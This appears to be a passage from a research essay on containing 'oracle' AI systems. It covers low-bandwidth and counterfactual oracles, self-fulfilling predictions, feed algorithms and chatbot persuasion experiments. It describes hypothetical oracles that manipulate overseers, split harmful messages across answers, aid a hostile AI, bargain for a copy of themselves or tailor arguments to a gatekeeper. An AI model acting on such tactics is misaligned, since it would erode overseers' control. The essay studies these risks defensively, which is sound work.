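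The guarantee covers only one answer. Suppose the designers are confident that any message of up to 5 bits is safe, which allows 32 answers, but their question has 1,024 possible answers. They might ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and a second oracle for the other 5. Each would choose from 32 checked answers, but the reader would combine the two halves, and nobody would have checked the 1,024 combinations. With four such answers, there would be more than a million combinations.

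Armstrong and O'Rourke think it is safe to split a question if people can check and reward each part before asking for the next. Suppose one of 1,024 chemical compounds, grouped into 32 families of 32, would make a good drug. One oracle names the family, and a second names the compound within it. If a laboratory can confirm the family first, the overseers can reward the first oracle and shut it down, so it has nothing to gain from the second oracle's answer. If the laboratory can only test individual compounds, both rewards depend on the combined answer. Each oracle could then supply half of a dangerous message if that would get them both released.

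A single oracle that answers many questions has the same opportunity. Its reward must therefore be *episodic*, meaning that it depends only on the current answer and the overseers settle it before asking another question. Otherwise the oracle might do best by giving a series of answers that are harmless individually but harmful in combination. The list limits what the oracle can do with one answer, but once it gives more than one, safety also depends on what it is trying to achieve.

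In an online discussion of *Oracle paper*, a commenter asked whether the proposal amounts to assuming that the AI will play nice. Armstrong replied that designers choose the oracle's reward, so they can in theory make it episodic, and can train the oracle that way if necessary.

But a system trained on episodic rewards may still end up optimizing for more than the current episode. A commenter on the forum post *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* gave the example of a training method that scrambles a model's settings whenever the model fails at a task and leaves them alone whenever it succeeds. This method evaluates only the latest task. If it runs for long enough, however, it should produce a model that makes sure it succeeds at every future task, because any other model would eventually fail and be scrambled.

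The commenter later agreed that the example doesn't apply to gradient descent, the usual training method for current models, which repeatedly adjusts a model's settings to reduce its error. Another commenter still thought that a system could learn to optimize for results in later episodes. In the real world, actions in one episode can affect the next, and the boundary between episodes exists only because the trainers put it there.

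### Answers that make themselves true

Even a single answer from a safe list can change the thing it describes. Suppose the list contains the companies on a stock exchange, and the question is which company's shares will do best over the next week. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest a reward of (|L| − r)/(|L| − 1), where |L| is the number of companies and r is the chosen company's rank at the end of the week. The reward is 1 for choosing the best performer and 0 for choosing the worst. With 101 companies, it is 0.9 for choosing the eleventh best.

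The overseers act on the answer, and if investors hear about it, they may buy the shares and push up the price. Suppose there are only two companies. If the oracle said nothing, Alder's shares would rise by 5% and Birch's by 2%. If being named adds 10 percentage points, both answers would come true:

| The oracle names | Alder rises by | Birch rises by | Was the oracle right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 5% | 2% | – |
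| Alder | 15% | 2% | Yes |
| Birch | 5% | 12% | Yes |

The oracle would earn the full reward either way, so it would effectively decide which company did best. If being named added just one point, Birch could reach at most 3%, and "Alder" would be the only correct answer.

Armstrong and O'Rourke call a question of this second kind *top answer preserving*. They add a blank answer to the list to represent the oracle's silence. A question is top answer preserving if the answer that would score best when people see only a blank would also score best when they read the oracle's answer. The answer can still affect the world, as when it raises Alder's shares by 6% rather than 5%, but it mustn't change which answer is best. To tell whether a question meets this condition, the overseers would need to know roughly how strongly people would react to each answer on the list.

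Researchers call the general problem *performative prediction*. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, defines it as a situation in which making a prediction can change reality. The change can also make the prediction less accurate. For example, a bank's model of credit risk may stop working once customers learn which financial details to alter.

The problem gets worse when the oracle gives probabilities and its reward depends on accuracy. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, imagines a founder who asks how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will also read the answer, which will affect how much they invest and how hard everyone works. Answers of 10%, 80% and 90% would each become accurate if announced, though 80% would be unstable.

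If the oracle is penalised by the square of its error, its expected penalty for announcing a self-fulfilling probability p is p(1 − p). That is 0.09 for both 10% and 90%, and 0.16 for 80%. The score therefore favours more extreme answers, whether they make the startup likely to fail or likely to succeed. If announcing a 0% chance of success would guarantee failure, the oracle could get a perfect score by ruining the company. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* describes the more general incentive for an oracle judged on accuracy to make the world easier to predict.

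An oracle could end up doing this without being deliberately trained to. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) lists several ways it could happen. The system might search through possible predictions for the one with the highest expected score. Or it might learn from historical data, which its predictions couldn't affect, and then be deployed with information that its predictions can now affect outcomes. The paper proposes making predictors compete in a zero-sum game. A predictor rewarded only for beating a rival gains nothing from making the world easier for both to predict.

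A fixed list helps with the strangest cases. *Predicting perverse donors* warns that a predictive AI could cause people to do things they would never have thought of, if some exotic prediction were more self-fulfilling than the ordinary ones and the AI could find it. An oracle that can only name companies on a stock exchange can't make such a prediction unless somebody has put it on the list.

Heitzig's solution removes the oracle's choice between self-fulfilling answers. The oracle reports a range of probabilities instead of one, and a rule set in advance determines the range. In the simplest case, one end is the probability if the oracle gave no information, and the other is the answer a one-number oracle would settle on if asked repeatedly. If the startup would have a 30% chance without a forecast, and the one-number oracle would settle on 10%, the oracle would report "10% to 30%".

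Heitzig also proves that a finite list of ranges can approximate any answer, so the method could work with a fixed list. But the rule can leave out some self-fulfilling values, such as the 90% in this example. Another version includes them all, but here it would have to report a range at least as wide as 10% to 90%, which would tell the founder very little. Both versions also need the oracle to estimate honestly how people would react to each possible report.

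### The counterfactual oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design tries to remove the oracle's reason for influencing people. A *counterfactual oracle* answers as though nobody will ever read what it says. It works like this:

1. The oracle gives an answer without knowing whether anyone will see it.
2. In a small random share of cases, perhaps 1%, the system hides the answer from everybody. An automated program waits for the outcome, scores the answer and rewards the oracle.
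3. In all other cases, the system shuts the oracle down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read the answer.

The oracle can earn a reward only for answers that nobody reads, so manipulating the reader gains it nothing. It also can't tell in advance which answers will count, so its best policy is to answer every question accurately. The scoring program uses a *proper scoring rule*, a formula that gives the highest expected score to an honest forecast. One such rule is −(F − o)², where F is the quantity to predict and o is the oracle's answer. Under this rule, the oracle does best by giving its expected value of F if nobody reads its answer.

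A counterfactual oracle doesn't need a list and can give long answers. It has less incentive to influence people, while a low-bandwidth oracle has less ability to, so the two designs would fail in different ways. If training accidentally produced a system that valued freedom more than its reward, a zero reward wouldn't stop it from writing a manipulative answer, but a short list would still limit what it could say.

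Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrated the counterfactual design with a small simulation of 26 fictional companies. When nobody sees the oracle's prediction, the companies' profits run from 25 for the first down to 0 for the last. When people do see it, a company's profit is 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of what the oracle predicted. A company that would otherwise have made 6 makes 7.8 if the oracle publicly predicts 6.

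They trained a simple neural network to predict the profit of any company they asked about, using only cases in which its answer was hidden. Its error fell to zero in those cases but not when people saw the answer, because it still predicted 6 for the company, which would make 7.8 once people saw that forecast. A public forecast would have to be 10.5 to come true, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

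These errors wouldn't matter to somebody who only wanted to know which companies were most profitable, because a correct hidden-world forecast raises every profit by the same 30% and leaves their order unchanged. But the simulation tests only accuracy. The network had a single hidden layer of 128 artificial neurons and could only output a number, so it couldn't have manipulated anybody, whatever its incentives were.

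Heitzig objects that a counterfactual oracle describes the wrong world. It predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer, which is no longer the situation once somebody reads it. How much this matters depends on the question. A town that asks how many people a hurricane would hurt may well want to know what will happen if it does nothing, but a founder who asks about her startup wants to know what will happen after her investors have seen the forecast.

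The oracle also needs real outcomes to learn from when its answers are hidden. If a hospital asks whether a treatment will work, somebody has to try the treatment without seeing the answer. The overseers can't respond to a hidden answer by asking another oracle the same question, because the first oracle might then predict what happens when people read the second one's answer.

In the discussion of *Oracle paper*, a commenter suggested telling the oracle to assume that all its future answers would be hidden as well. Armstrong pointed out that its answers would then describe a very unlikely world, full of frustrated overseers. If 1% of answers are hidden, the chance that ten in a row are hidden is one in 10²⁰. He preferred to hide answers less often and never ask again, although this gives the oracle fewer cases to learn from.

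Different organisations could undermine each other's oracles too. A commenter on the post about counterfactual oracles and supervised learning imagined several groups, each with its own oracle. When one group hides its oracle's answer, people may still be reading the others'. Unless the groups hide their answers at the same time, each oracle learns from a world that the other oracles are influencing, and they could all learn to make manipulative predictions.

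A more basic problem arises when the oracle predicts something that a person or machine will write. In 2019, Armstrong offered $1,000 in a forum post, *Contest*, for good questions to ask the two kinds of oracle. One entrant suggested asking a counterfactual oracle to predict the most useful message you would send back to yourself from a week in the future, but warned against chaining such messages to see further ahead. If a hostile AI appeared in the world where the oracle's answers stayed hidden, it could write the message. An accurate prediction of a manipulative message is itself manipulative, so the oracle could cause harm even if it had no goal of doing so.

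### Harmless answers to serious questions

A similar thing could happen with a list. Another comment on *Contest* describes a low-bandwidth oracle that has to recommend one of several courses of action when a hostile AI is about to appear. One of the options would stop the hostile AI. If that AI would give the oracle the maximum reward after taking over, the oracle does best by recommending a different option. Each option might look ordinary, such as funding one research team rather than another.

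An answer can do harm even if the oracle never escapes, though escape is the only kind of disaster in Armstrong and O'Rourke's model. Suppose a general plans to retaliate against any incoming missile and asks whether a radar signal is one. A mistaken "yes" could start a war. As with the surgeon's question about a tumour, the effect depends on the question and on what the person plans to do with the answer, so checking the word "yes" wouldn't reveal the danger.

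The overseers may also not know enough to check the list. Suppose doctors want to choose between ten doses of a new drug, some of which are fatal. If the doctors knew which ones, they could take them off the list, but then they would have less need for an oracle. If they listed only doses they knew were safe, they might exclude the only one that works.

In chess, for example, a player typically has a few dozen legal moves, so advice about the next move carries only about five bits. Even so, one of those moves may lose the game. Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2020), in *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*, propose using chess to practise dealing with oracles. Some of their oracles would try to make the player lose by giving deceptively bad advice, and the player wouldn't know which kind of oracle was giving the advice. Restricting the oracle to legal moves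 would not protect the player from this. The player would have to understand the game well enough to reject bad moves, or find out from experience whether the oracle could be trusted.

Armstrong's example in *Contest* has a much longer list. Someone wants to fund one of a million projects on AI safety but doesn't know which. They ask a low-bandwidth oracle to choose one, then pick another at random themselves and fund both for a year. They reward the oracle if they judge that its choice did better. This lets people use an oracle for questions whose answers they couldn't recognise in advance, as long as they can compare the results afterwards.

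But one choice from a million carries about 20 bits, and nobody could carefully check a million projects for hidden dangers. The reward also depends on how good the project looks to the judges after a year, so an oracle that maximised the reward would favour projects that impress people quickly over ones whose benefits take a decade to appear.

A short list might also be too restrictive to be useful. In *AI box question*, a forum user asked whether a superintelligence would still be dangerous if it could only say things like "yes", "no", "maybe" and "the first option". One user replied that this restriction might work in theory, but doubted that such limited answers would be enough to save the world. The user added that, in practice, developers need to see much more than a system's official answers to debug it, and that other people could steal the technology and run it without the restrictions.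 In another reply, a user doubted that developers would even try to confine advanced systems, since people were already eager to give current ones full access to the web.

### Feeds that only choose

Many systems already in use do little except choose from a list. A social media *feed algorithm* decides which of other people's posts users see and in what order. This is similar to a low-bandwidth oracle, except that nobody has checked that the posts are harmless.

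A feed is also a fairly wide channel if we count its possible messages. There are about 10¹⁵⁸ ways to order 100 posts, so an ordering can carry roughly 525 bits, more than a 55-word message. But most of these orderings would affect a reader in almost the same way, so experiments are a better guide to a feed's influence.

The largest early experiments took place during the 2020 US election. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess and colleagues (2023) replaced the usual feeds of consenting Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones, which show the newest posts first. People spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political and untrustworthy content on both, and less uncivil content on Facebook. But the change had no detectable effect on their political attitudes or on polarisation.

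The experiment was part of a collaboration between academics and Meta, which owns both platforms. Garcia's (2023) commentary on the first four papers, *Influence of Facebook algorithms on political polarization tested*, concluded that they showed the limits of trying to depolarise people by changing their feeds. According to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, showing people fewer reshared posts, or less content from people who agreed with them, also did not change their attitudes.

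Changing a feed to chronological order alters many things at once, and some of their effects may cancel out. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) tested a more specific change on X, formerly Twitter, during the 2024 presidential campaign. The researchers built a browser extension that reordered people's feeds as they loaded, without the company's help. They used a language model to find political posts that expressed hostility to the other party or antidemocratic attitudes, such as support for political violence.

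The experiment lasted ten days, and the first three were an unaltered baseline. One group of participants then had all these posts moved far down their feeds, and another had extra ones inserted near posts they would have seen anyway. Each group had its own control group with a normal feed. The 1,256 people who completed the study rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

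*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, reports that moving the hostile posts down made people 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than the control group (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 4.1). Adding such posts made people 2.5 degrees colder (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 4.8). Piccardi and colleagues compare each change to about three years of the long-term trend in American polarisation. About 74% of participants noticed no effect from the extension on their experience.

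Both effects are small, and their intervals come close to zero. However, the group with fewer hostile posts provides an unusually clean test of selection, because the extension only reordered the posts in their feeds. People in this group also felt less angry while scrolling, by 5 points out of 100, but the researchers found no significant effect on their emotions after the experiment.

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) found a reason why the Meta experiment might have missed an effect. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned American users of X to its algorithmic or chronological feed and paid them to use it for about seven weeks. Some of the 4,965 people who finished had been using the algorithmic feed before the study and others had not, so the researchers could measure the effects of both turning the algorithm on and turning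 it off.

| Outcome | Effect of turning the algorithm on (pp) | Effect of turning it off (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritised issues important to Republicans, such as immigration | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Held a negative view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the effects of turning the algorithm on were statistically significant, and none of the effects of turning it off were. A small sample doesn't explain the difference, since about three times as many people were in the part of the study that turned the algorithm off.

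Gauthier and colleagues think the difference comes from the accounts people follow. The algorithm showed people more posts from conservative activists, and some of them began to follow those accounts. Someone who later turns the algorithm off still follows those accounts and sees their posts. An experiment that only turns the algorithm off could therefore find no effect even if turning it on had changed people's views.

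Another possible explanation is that the two groups were different kinds of people. Only 24% of participants had been using the chronological feed, which they had to select themselves, and these people may have been more easily influenced for reasons the researchers couldn't measure. Besides reordering posts, the algorithm added some from accounts that people didn't follow. It had no detectable effect on party loyalty or hostility towards the other party.

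These experiments suggest that a system that only selects what people see can change some of their political views by a small amount, even if they don't notice. It doesn't always do so, but finding no change after turning such a system off isn't good evidence that it never had an effect. The two studies of X don't directly confirm each other, because one changed people's feelings about the opposing party and the other changed their opinions on policy and current events. The effects may also differ on another platform, or on the same platform after its owner changes the algorithm.

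### Suggested words

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant whose suggested sentences favoured one side, and they could accept, edit or ignore each suggestion. Their posts tended to favour that side too, and so did their opinions in a survey afterwards.

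The assistant composed its suggestions, so it had a much wider channel than a system with a fixed list. But having the final choice didn't fully protect the writers' opinions. An overseer who can reject an oracle's recommendation may be in a similar position if she starts her own thinking from it.

### One choice and many

Each choice a feed makes has very little influence. In the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, the extension moved down an average of 85 hostile posts per person per day, or about 600 over seven days, to produce a change of about 2 degrees. A single selection can also have little effect when people have little reason to follow it, as when the chatbot in the bookshop experiment listed sponsored books first without promoting them.

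An oracle's answer can be much more influential than one position in a feed, because somebody asked a question and is waiting to act on the reply. But Armstrong and O'Rourke's safety argument relies on treating each answer separately, and a feed is a continuous series of choices. Participants in the reranking experiment saw an average of 158 posts a day. A post that seems harmless by itself can lead someone to follow an account, which then affects what they see for months.

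Resetting the system's memory might not prevent this build-up, because much of it happens outside the system. X's users kept following the same accounts after the algorithm was gone. People who consult an oracle every day will likewise remember its earlier answers, and may have hired staff or started projects because of them, even if the oracle begins each session with no memory.

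## How much does it matter that a chatbot cannot see the results of what it says?

Resetting an oracle after each session can stop it from learning what its overseers did with its answers, though it doesn't erase what the overseers remember.

A chatbot can learn about people from its training, the current conversation or later news of what somebody did. Training on human writing teaches it how people in general think and what tends to convince them. During a conversation about an old bridge, it might discover that a town councillor cares more about cost than safety, and change its argument to suit. But without memory or internet access, it will probably never find out whether she later spoke about the bridge at a council meeting.

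### What one bit of observation can buy

Suppose a chatbot is trying to get an obedient walker to go north, but can only tell him "keep going" or "turn round". He is equally likely to be walking north or south. If the chatbot can't see which, either message has a 50% chance of sending him north. If it can see, it can choose the right message every time, so one bit of observation removes one bit of uncertainty about which way he will go. A chatbot that could say "go north" wouldn't need the observation.

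The *Touchette–Lloyd inequality* turns this into a general rule. Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd first published it in 2000, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*:

ΔH ≤ ΔH(max blind) + I(X;A)

X is the state of the world before the system acts, and A is the action it chooses, such as a message. H stands for *entropy*, which measures uncertainty in bits. Thirty-two equally likely possibilities have an entropy of 5 bits.

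- ΔH is the entropy before the action minus the entropy afterwards, or how much more predictable the world has become.
- ΔH(max blind) is the largest reduction possible for a system that acts without looking, given whatever starting probabilities suit it best.
- I(X;A) is the *mutual information* between the state and the action, or how many bits the action reveals about the state. It is zero if the system acts without looking.

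For the walker, the blind term is 0 and the mutual information is 1 bit. Touchette and Lloyd explain in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* that each bit of information lets a controller remove at most one more bit of uncertainty than it could blind. If the chatbot were wrong about the walker's direction 10% of the time, then by their formula, it would have only 0.53 bits of information and could remove no more than that much uncertainty.

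A guessing game shows how little a few bits can achieve. A computer secretly picks one of the 32 five-bit strings, all equally likely, and the player enters a string. If the two match, the computer outputs 00000, and otherwise it outputs the string it picked. The player wants to make the output as predictable as possible.

A player who sees nothing can do no better than enter a string like 11111. The output is then 00000 in two cases out of 32, never 11111, and each of the other 30 strings once. The remaining uncertainty is (2/32) × 4 + (30/32) × 5, or 4.94 bits. A player who sees some of the digits can copy them and guess 1 for the rest.

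| Digits seen | Chance that the output is 00000 | Uncertainty left (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2/32 | 4.94 |
| 1 | 3/32 | 4.85 |
| 2 | 5/32 | 4.64 |
| 3 | 9/32 | 4.11 |
| 4 | 17/32 | 2.83 |
| 5 | 32/32 | 0 |

Seeing the first digit removes less than a tenth of a bit of uncertainty, while the fifth removes nearly three bits. The inequality allows this because it limits the total reduction, not the gain from each extra digit. *Proof Explained*, a guide to the theorem, calculates that the blind term in this game is 1 bit. A blind player can remove that much if the secret string is equally likely to be 00000 or 11111, because entering 11111 then always produces 00000. A player who sees four digits could therefore remove at most 5 bits, but actually removes 2.17.

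The inequality would be false if it compared the sighted player with a blind one who faces the same starting probabilities, though that comparison might seem fairer. *Proof Explained* describes a harsher game in which a wrong guess produces a random string other than 00000. Suppose the secret string is one of two, equally likely. A player who knows which one it is can always get 00000, so one bit of information removes the one bit of uncertainty. A blind player guesses wrong at least half the time and raises the uncertainty from 1 bit to about 3.5. Information can therefore be worth much more than its size in bits when a mistake makes matters worse. A chatbot that tried the wrong plea on a suspicious overseer might be in that position.

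Limiting a system's outputs also limits how much of its knowledge it can use. If it can send only one of two messages, I(X;A) can't exceed one bit, even if it has read all of the reader's letters. In the original game, a player who sees all five digits but may enter only 11111 or 01111 does no better than one who sees a single digit.

### A password and a lock

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, proposed a similar rule about how precisely a system can steer the world towards any goal. A system that can reliably bring about any one of 1,024 outcomes on demand performs 10 *bits of optimisation*. Wentworth conjectured that observing *n* bits could add at most *n* bits of optimisation.

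He later found a counterexample, with help from a commenter. In it, a machine carries out any instruction up to a million bits long, but only if the instruction comes with a 50-bit password. A system that has to guess the password succeeds one time in 2⁵⁰, so on average it gets about a billionth of a bit of instructions through. A system that has seen the password gets the full million bits through, so 50 bits of observation add about a million bits of optimisation.

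This doesn't contradict Touchette and Lloyd, because their inequality concerns only how predictable the outcome is. Without the password, the machine almost certainly does nothing, so its behavior is about as predictable as when it obeys a particular instruction. Wentworth's definition counts how many outcomes the system could choose between, and the password increases that number enormously.

*Do-Divergence* proves another limit by comparing a system that looks before it acts with one that takes the same mix of actions at random. It follows that if observing *n* bits lets the first system succeed every time, the second must succeed at least one time in 2ⁿ. One bit can turn a 50% chance into a certainty, and 50 bits can turn a chance of one in 10¹⁵ into a certainty. If only one argument in 1,024 would work on each kind of gatekeeper, and it was a different one for each kind, the system would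 have to learn at least 10 bits about a particular gatekeeper to pick the right argument reliably. Two words of ordinary text carry about that much information, but it would have to be information about which argument would work on her.

None of these results limits how much harm a blind system can do. A chatbot that recommended the same fatal dose to everyone could kill people without learning anything about them. General knowledge from training can also have large effects. For example, a system that knows which catalyst makes ammonia can help people anywhere produce fertiliser or explosives. But without observation, it is hard for a system to choose who gets hurt or to find the argument that would persuade a particular overseer.

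### What conversation adds to a message

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues measured how much several of these kinds of knowledge add to persuasion in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025). They ran three experiments with 76,977 UK adults between December 2024 and May 2025, covering 707 political issues. Each person in the treatment groups had a conversation of two to ten turns with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them. They measured changes of opinion in the same way as in the later experiments with debaters.

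Some people read a 200-word message instead of talking with the model, so it couldn't adapt to anything they said. A conversation was 41% more persuasive than a message for GPT-4o and 52% more persuasive for GPT-4.5. A single message still had an effect of roughly 7 percentage points, about two thirds that of a conversation.

Seeing people's replies may explain only part of this difference. The conversations lasted seven turns on average, so the models also had room for more words and claims. A better test would show people the model's side of somebody else's conversation, which would be just as long but not adapted to them.

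Other evidence shows that messages can persuade without any reply from the reader. Bocconi University describes a study of nearly 26,000 Americans in which 24 models wrote messages of about 200 words on US policy. The messages moved opinions by 5.77 percentage points on average, about as much as messages written by humans.

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested *personalisation*, which means giving the model information about the person in advance. Some models received a participant's starting opinion and written reasons for it. Others also received, or were trained on, details such as age, education and party. Personalisation added only 0.43 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than 1 point.

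Knowing someone may still be more useful than this suggests. The models without a file could learn about people during the conversation, so the experiment measured only the added benefit of having a file. Information about people helps only if different people need different messages. In these experiments, telling the model to use facts and evidence worked better on average than seven other approaches, so there may have been little to gain from tailoring. A gatekeeper's private doubts about her job might also be far more useful than her age or party.

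Larger models were somewhat more persuasive. A tenfold increase in the computing power used for a model's initial training was associated with a gain of 1.59 percentage points. But two versions of GPT-4o, which the researchers thought were the same size, differed by 3.5 points, more than the predicted gain from a hundredfold increase in computing power. Their developer had given them different *post-training*, the further training that shapes how a model behaves.

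### Learning from other people's reactions

Developers can also train a chatbot on the results of earlier conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 conversations with GPT-4o, and how far each had changed the participant's opinion, to train a *reward model*, a second model that scores possible replies, here by how persuasive they are likely to be. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest score.

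This added 2.32 percentage points to the effect of two open models, which outside developers can modify. The smaller model's effect rose from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the older version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only about 0.6 points, perhaps because their replies varied less, so the reward model had less to choose from. Training the open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations had no detectable effect on their persuasiveness.

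So a chatbot that has no memory and never sees the result of its own conversation can still benefit from the results of earlier ones, if its developers collect them and use them in training. In this study, however, the results were survey answers given straight after the conversation. In the petition experiments, the chatbots best at changing opinions weren't noticeably better at collecting signatures. A chatbot trained on opinions might therefore not become much better at getting people to act, unless its developers also had records of purchases, donations or other actions.

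The researchers also looked at the combinations of model, instructions, personalisation and training that they predicted would be most persuasive. Conversations that used these combinations shifted opinions by 15.9 percentage points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition. Among people who initially disagreed, the shift was 26.5 points. These figures are for the best models of May 2025, so they don't measure what newer ones could do.

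### Plans with many steps

Persuading someone to do one thing immediately may need no feedback beyond the conversation. But in a longer plan, a system that can't see results has to get every step right the first time. As an invented example, if a plan has ten steps that each work 80% of the time, the whole plan works only 11% of the time. If the system could see which steps had failed and retry each of them once, every step would have a 96% chance of working and the plan would succeed 66% of the time. However, some mistakes, such as making an overseer suspicious, might not allow a second attempt.

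Touchette and Lloyd simulated an extreme case, in which a number between 0 and 1 changes at every step by a fixed formula and jumps around unpredictably. A controller that kept measuring the number and making small adjustments held it near 0.74 for 100 steps. When the controller switched off, the number started jumping around again.

People's opinions drift after a conversation ends, though they aren't chaotic in this way. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. A system trying to win the councillor's vote in the spring would have to speak to her again shortly beforehand. If it can't start a conversation or find out when the vote is, it depends on her coming back at the right time.

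A chatbot also has a hard time enforcing a promise when it can't see whether anyone has kept it. An overseer might offer to copy an oracle to another computer in return for the design of a valuable drug. The oracle can't punish her for breaking her word if it hands over the design first, and it can't check that she has made the copy if it insists that she act first. Threats have the same weakness, because the oracle wouldn't know when to carry them out. People keep many promises that nobody checks, so some bargains might still work.

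A chatbot can get around part of this problem by having a person see the results and choose the next step. For example, it could write a plan that tells the councillor to go to the local newspaper if the council refuses, and to start a petition if the newspaper isn't interested. This requires a willing user and enough words to describe the alternatives, so a chatbot limited to "yes" and "no" couldn't do it in a single answer.

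### Memory and people who come back

The simplest way for a chatbot to learn what happened is for the user to tell it. If the councillor comes back and types "I raised the bridge at the meeting and they laughed", she has given it ten words, or about 60 bits on the scale used earlier. A chatbot without memory would have no record of its earlier advice unless she pasted in the old conversation. It would still depend on her telling the truth.

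Stored memory makes this automatic and lets a system compare what worked over many conversations. *MERIT* (Kirti, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for selling car insurance. The system keeps records of past sessions, the customer's apparent trust, the concessions each side made and which persuasive strategies worked. It also keeps a library of successful replies for each customer, with notes on why they worked. When the customer returns to renew a policy, the system adds the relevant records to the chatbot's instructions, so the chatbot can adapt to that customer without further training of the underlying model.

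Kirti and colleagues tested the system on 60 fictional customers whose conversations covered more than ten years of renewals. Its replies scored 4.10 out of 5 for persuasive appeal with one underlying model and 4.74 with another, and it beat other memory systems on every measure. But language models had written most of the customers' side of the conversations, and no real person decided whether to buy insurance. The test shows how a developer could build a persuasive chatbot with memory, but it didn't measure how much memory would help the chatbot persuade real people.

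There is little evidence about real people who return to a chatbot. In *Talk2AI*, Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues (2026) had 770 Italian adults talk to the same AI model about the same topic once a week for four weeks. After each session, participants said how much their opinion had changed and how they would divide an imaginary €100 between themselves and a charity. Carrillo and colleagues published the data for other researchers to analyse but did not test whether the model's influence grew from week to week. They started with 2,644 registered users, so the people who finished may have been unusually interested in talking to an AI. Most studies of returning users will have this problem, since people who dislike a chatbot tend to stop using it.

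The week-long study of romance scams didn't compare AIs with and without memory of the people they talked to, so it can't show how much memory contributed to the AI's success.

Deleting an oracle's memory makes it harder for the oracle to carry out a plan over several sessions, and limiting its reward to the current question is meant to remove its incentive to try. Neither measure controls what the overseers reveal in their next question. If they ask the oracle to improve a design that broke during testing, they reveal that somebody built the design, how the test went and that they still want the oracle's help.

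## Can small effects add up through many users or a well-chosen target?

An oracle that answers one question a day for two overseers has a narrow channel. A commercial chatbot could have equally strict limits in each conversation and still have a wide channel in total, because so many people use it. OpenAI says ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI Expands Dots AI To ChatGPT Plus With New Automation* (2026). The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* reports that the figure passed 1 billion only in August 2026.

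If ChatGPT could send each of these people only a single yes or no per week, it would still send 1.2 billion bits a week, enough to encode as many as 3.6 million 55-word messages. But influence doesn't add up as easily as bits do. If a million people each get slightly bad advice about a different purchase, the errors may have no common effect. Small effects on many people matter when the outcome depends on how many of them do the same thing, as in an election, or when influencing one person out of a great many is enough.

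### Mass influence

Suppose a campaign invites a million people to discuss a petition with a chatbot. If 2% accept, and each of those 20,000 conversations raises the chance of signing by 20 percentage points, the campaign gains 4,000 signatures. The 20 points are close to the 19.7 that Hackenburg and colleagues measured in their second petition experiment. The 2% is a guess, and the result depends on it as much as on the size of the effect.

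A small field test suggests that 2% is too high. In February 2025, Chen, Kalla and colleagues ran ads on Meta's platforms inviting people to talk to a chatbot (*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, 2025). The ads reached 14,523 accounts and got 650 clicks, but only 55 people, or 0.38% of the accounts, typed anything to the chatbot. At this rate, a million invitations would produce about 3,800 conversations and 760 extra signatures.

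Chen and colleagues then offered $1 for a conversation. Of the 8,253 people who saw this ad, 248 took part, but 59% of them saw the chatbot's greeting and never replied. Another 29 replied once and stopped. Overall, 1.2% of the people who saw the ad replied at least once, about three times the unpaid rate.

People who answer an ad may also be harder to persuade than people in experiments. When Chen and colleagues compared transcripts, paid survey participants seemed more persuadable or more willing to engage than people recruited through Meta ads. Hackenburg and colleagues also warn that their petition results may be hard to scale, since their participants were paid for their attention. They suspect the main obstacle is getting people to engage at all, because their eight persuasion strategies differed so little in effect. Switching from the worst strategy to the best would raise the number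 of extra signatures by less than half, whereas paying people $1 roughly tripled the number who replied.

A campaign that uses chatbots might also annoy the people it contacts. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) asked people in the US and the UK to imagine that a campaign they disagreed with had contacted them through a human or a chatbot. It reports penalties for trying to persuade people and for using AI. These are reactions to an imagined message, so they don't show how many people would ignore a real one.

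Even 760 acts can matter in a close election. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000. In most elections, though, a few hundred votes wouldn't change the outcome.

The engagement problem is also much smaller for a company whose chatbot people already use. The readers in the bookshop experiment by Salvi and colleagues were choosing a book anyway, and the chatbot nearly tripled the share who picked a sponsored one. Suppose that one in 1,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users asked about a particular issue, and slanted answers led one in 100 of them to do something they otherwise wouldn't have. That would be 12,000 people a week, without any advertising. Both rates are invented to illustrate how a very weak effect can influence more people than a strong one if the audience is already there.

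### What a persuaded voter costs

Chen and colleagues used their field test to estimate what it costs to win over one voter. They compared chatbots with YouTube ads that viewers can't skip.

| Method | Cost per view or conversation | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube ad | $0.05 | $100 |
| Chatbot, unpaid users from Meta | $3.68 | $74 |
| Chatbot, Meta users offered $1 | $2.64 | $53 |
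| Chatbot, paid survey participants | $2.39 | $48 |

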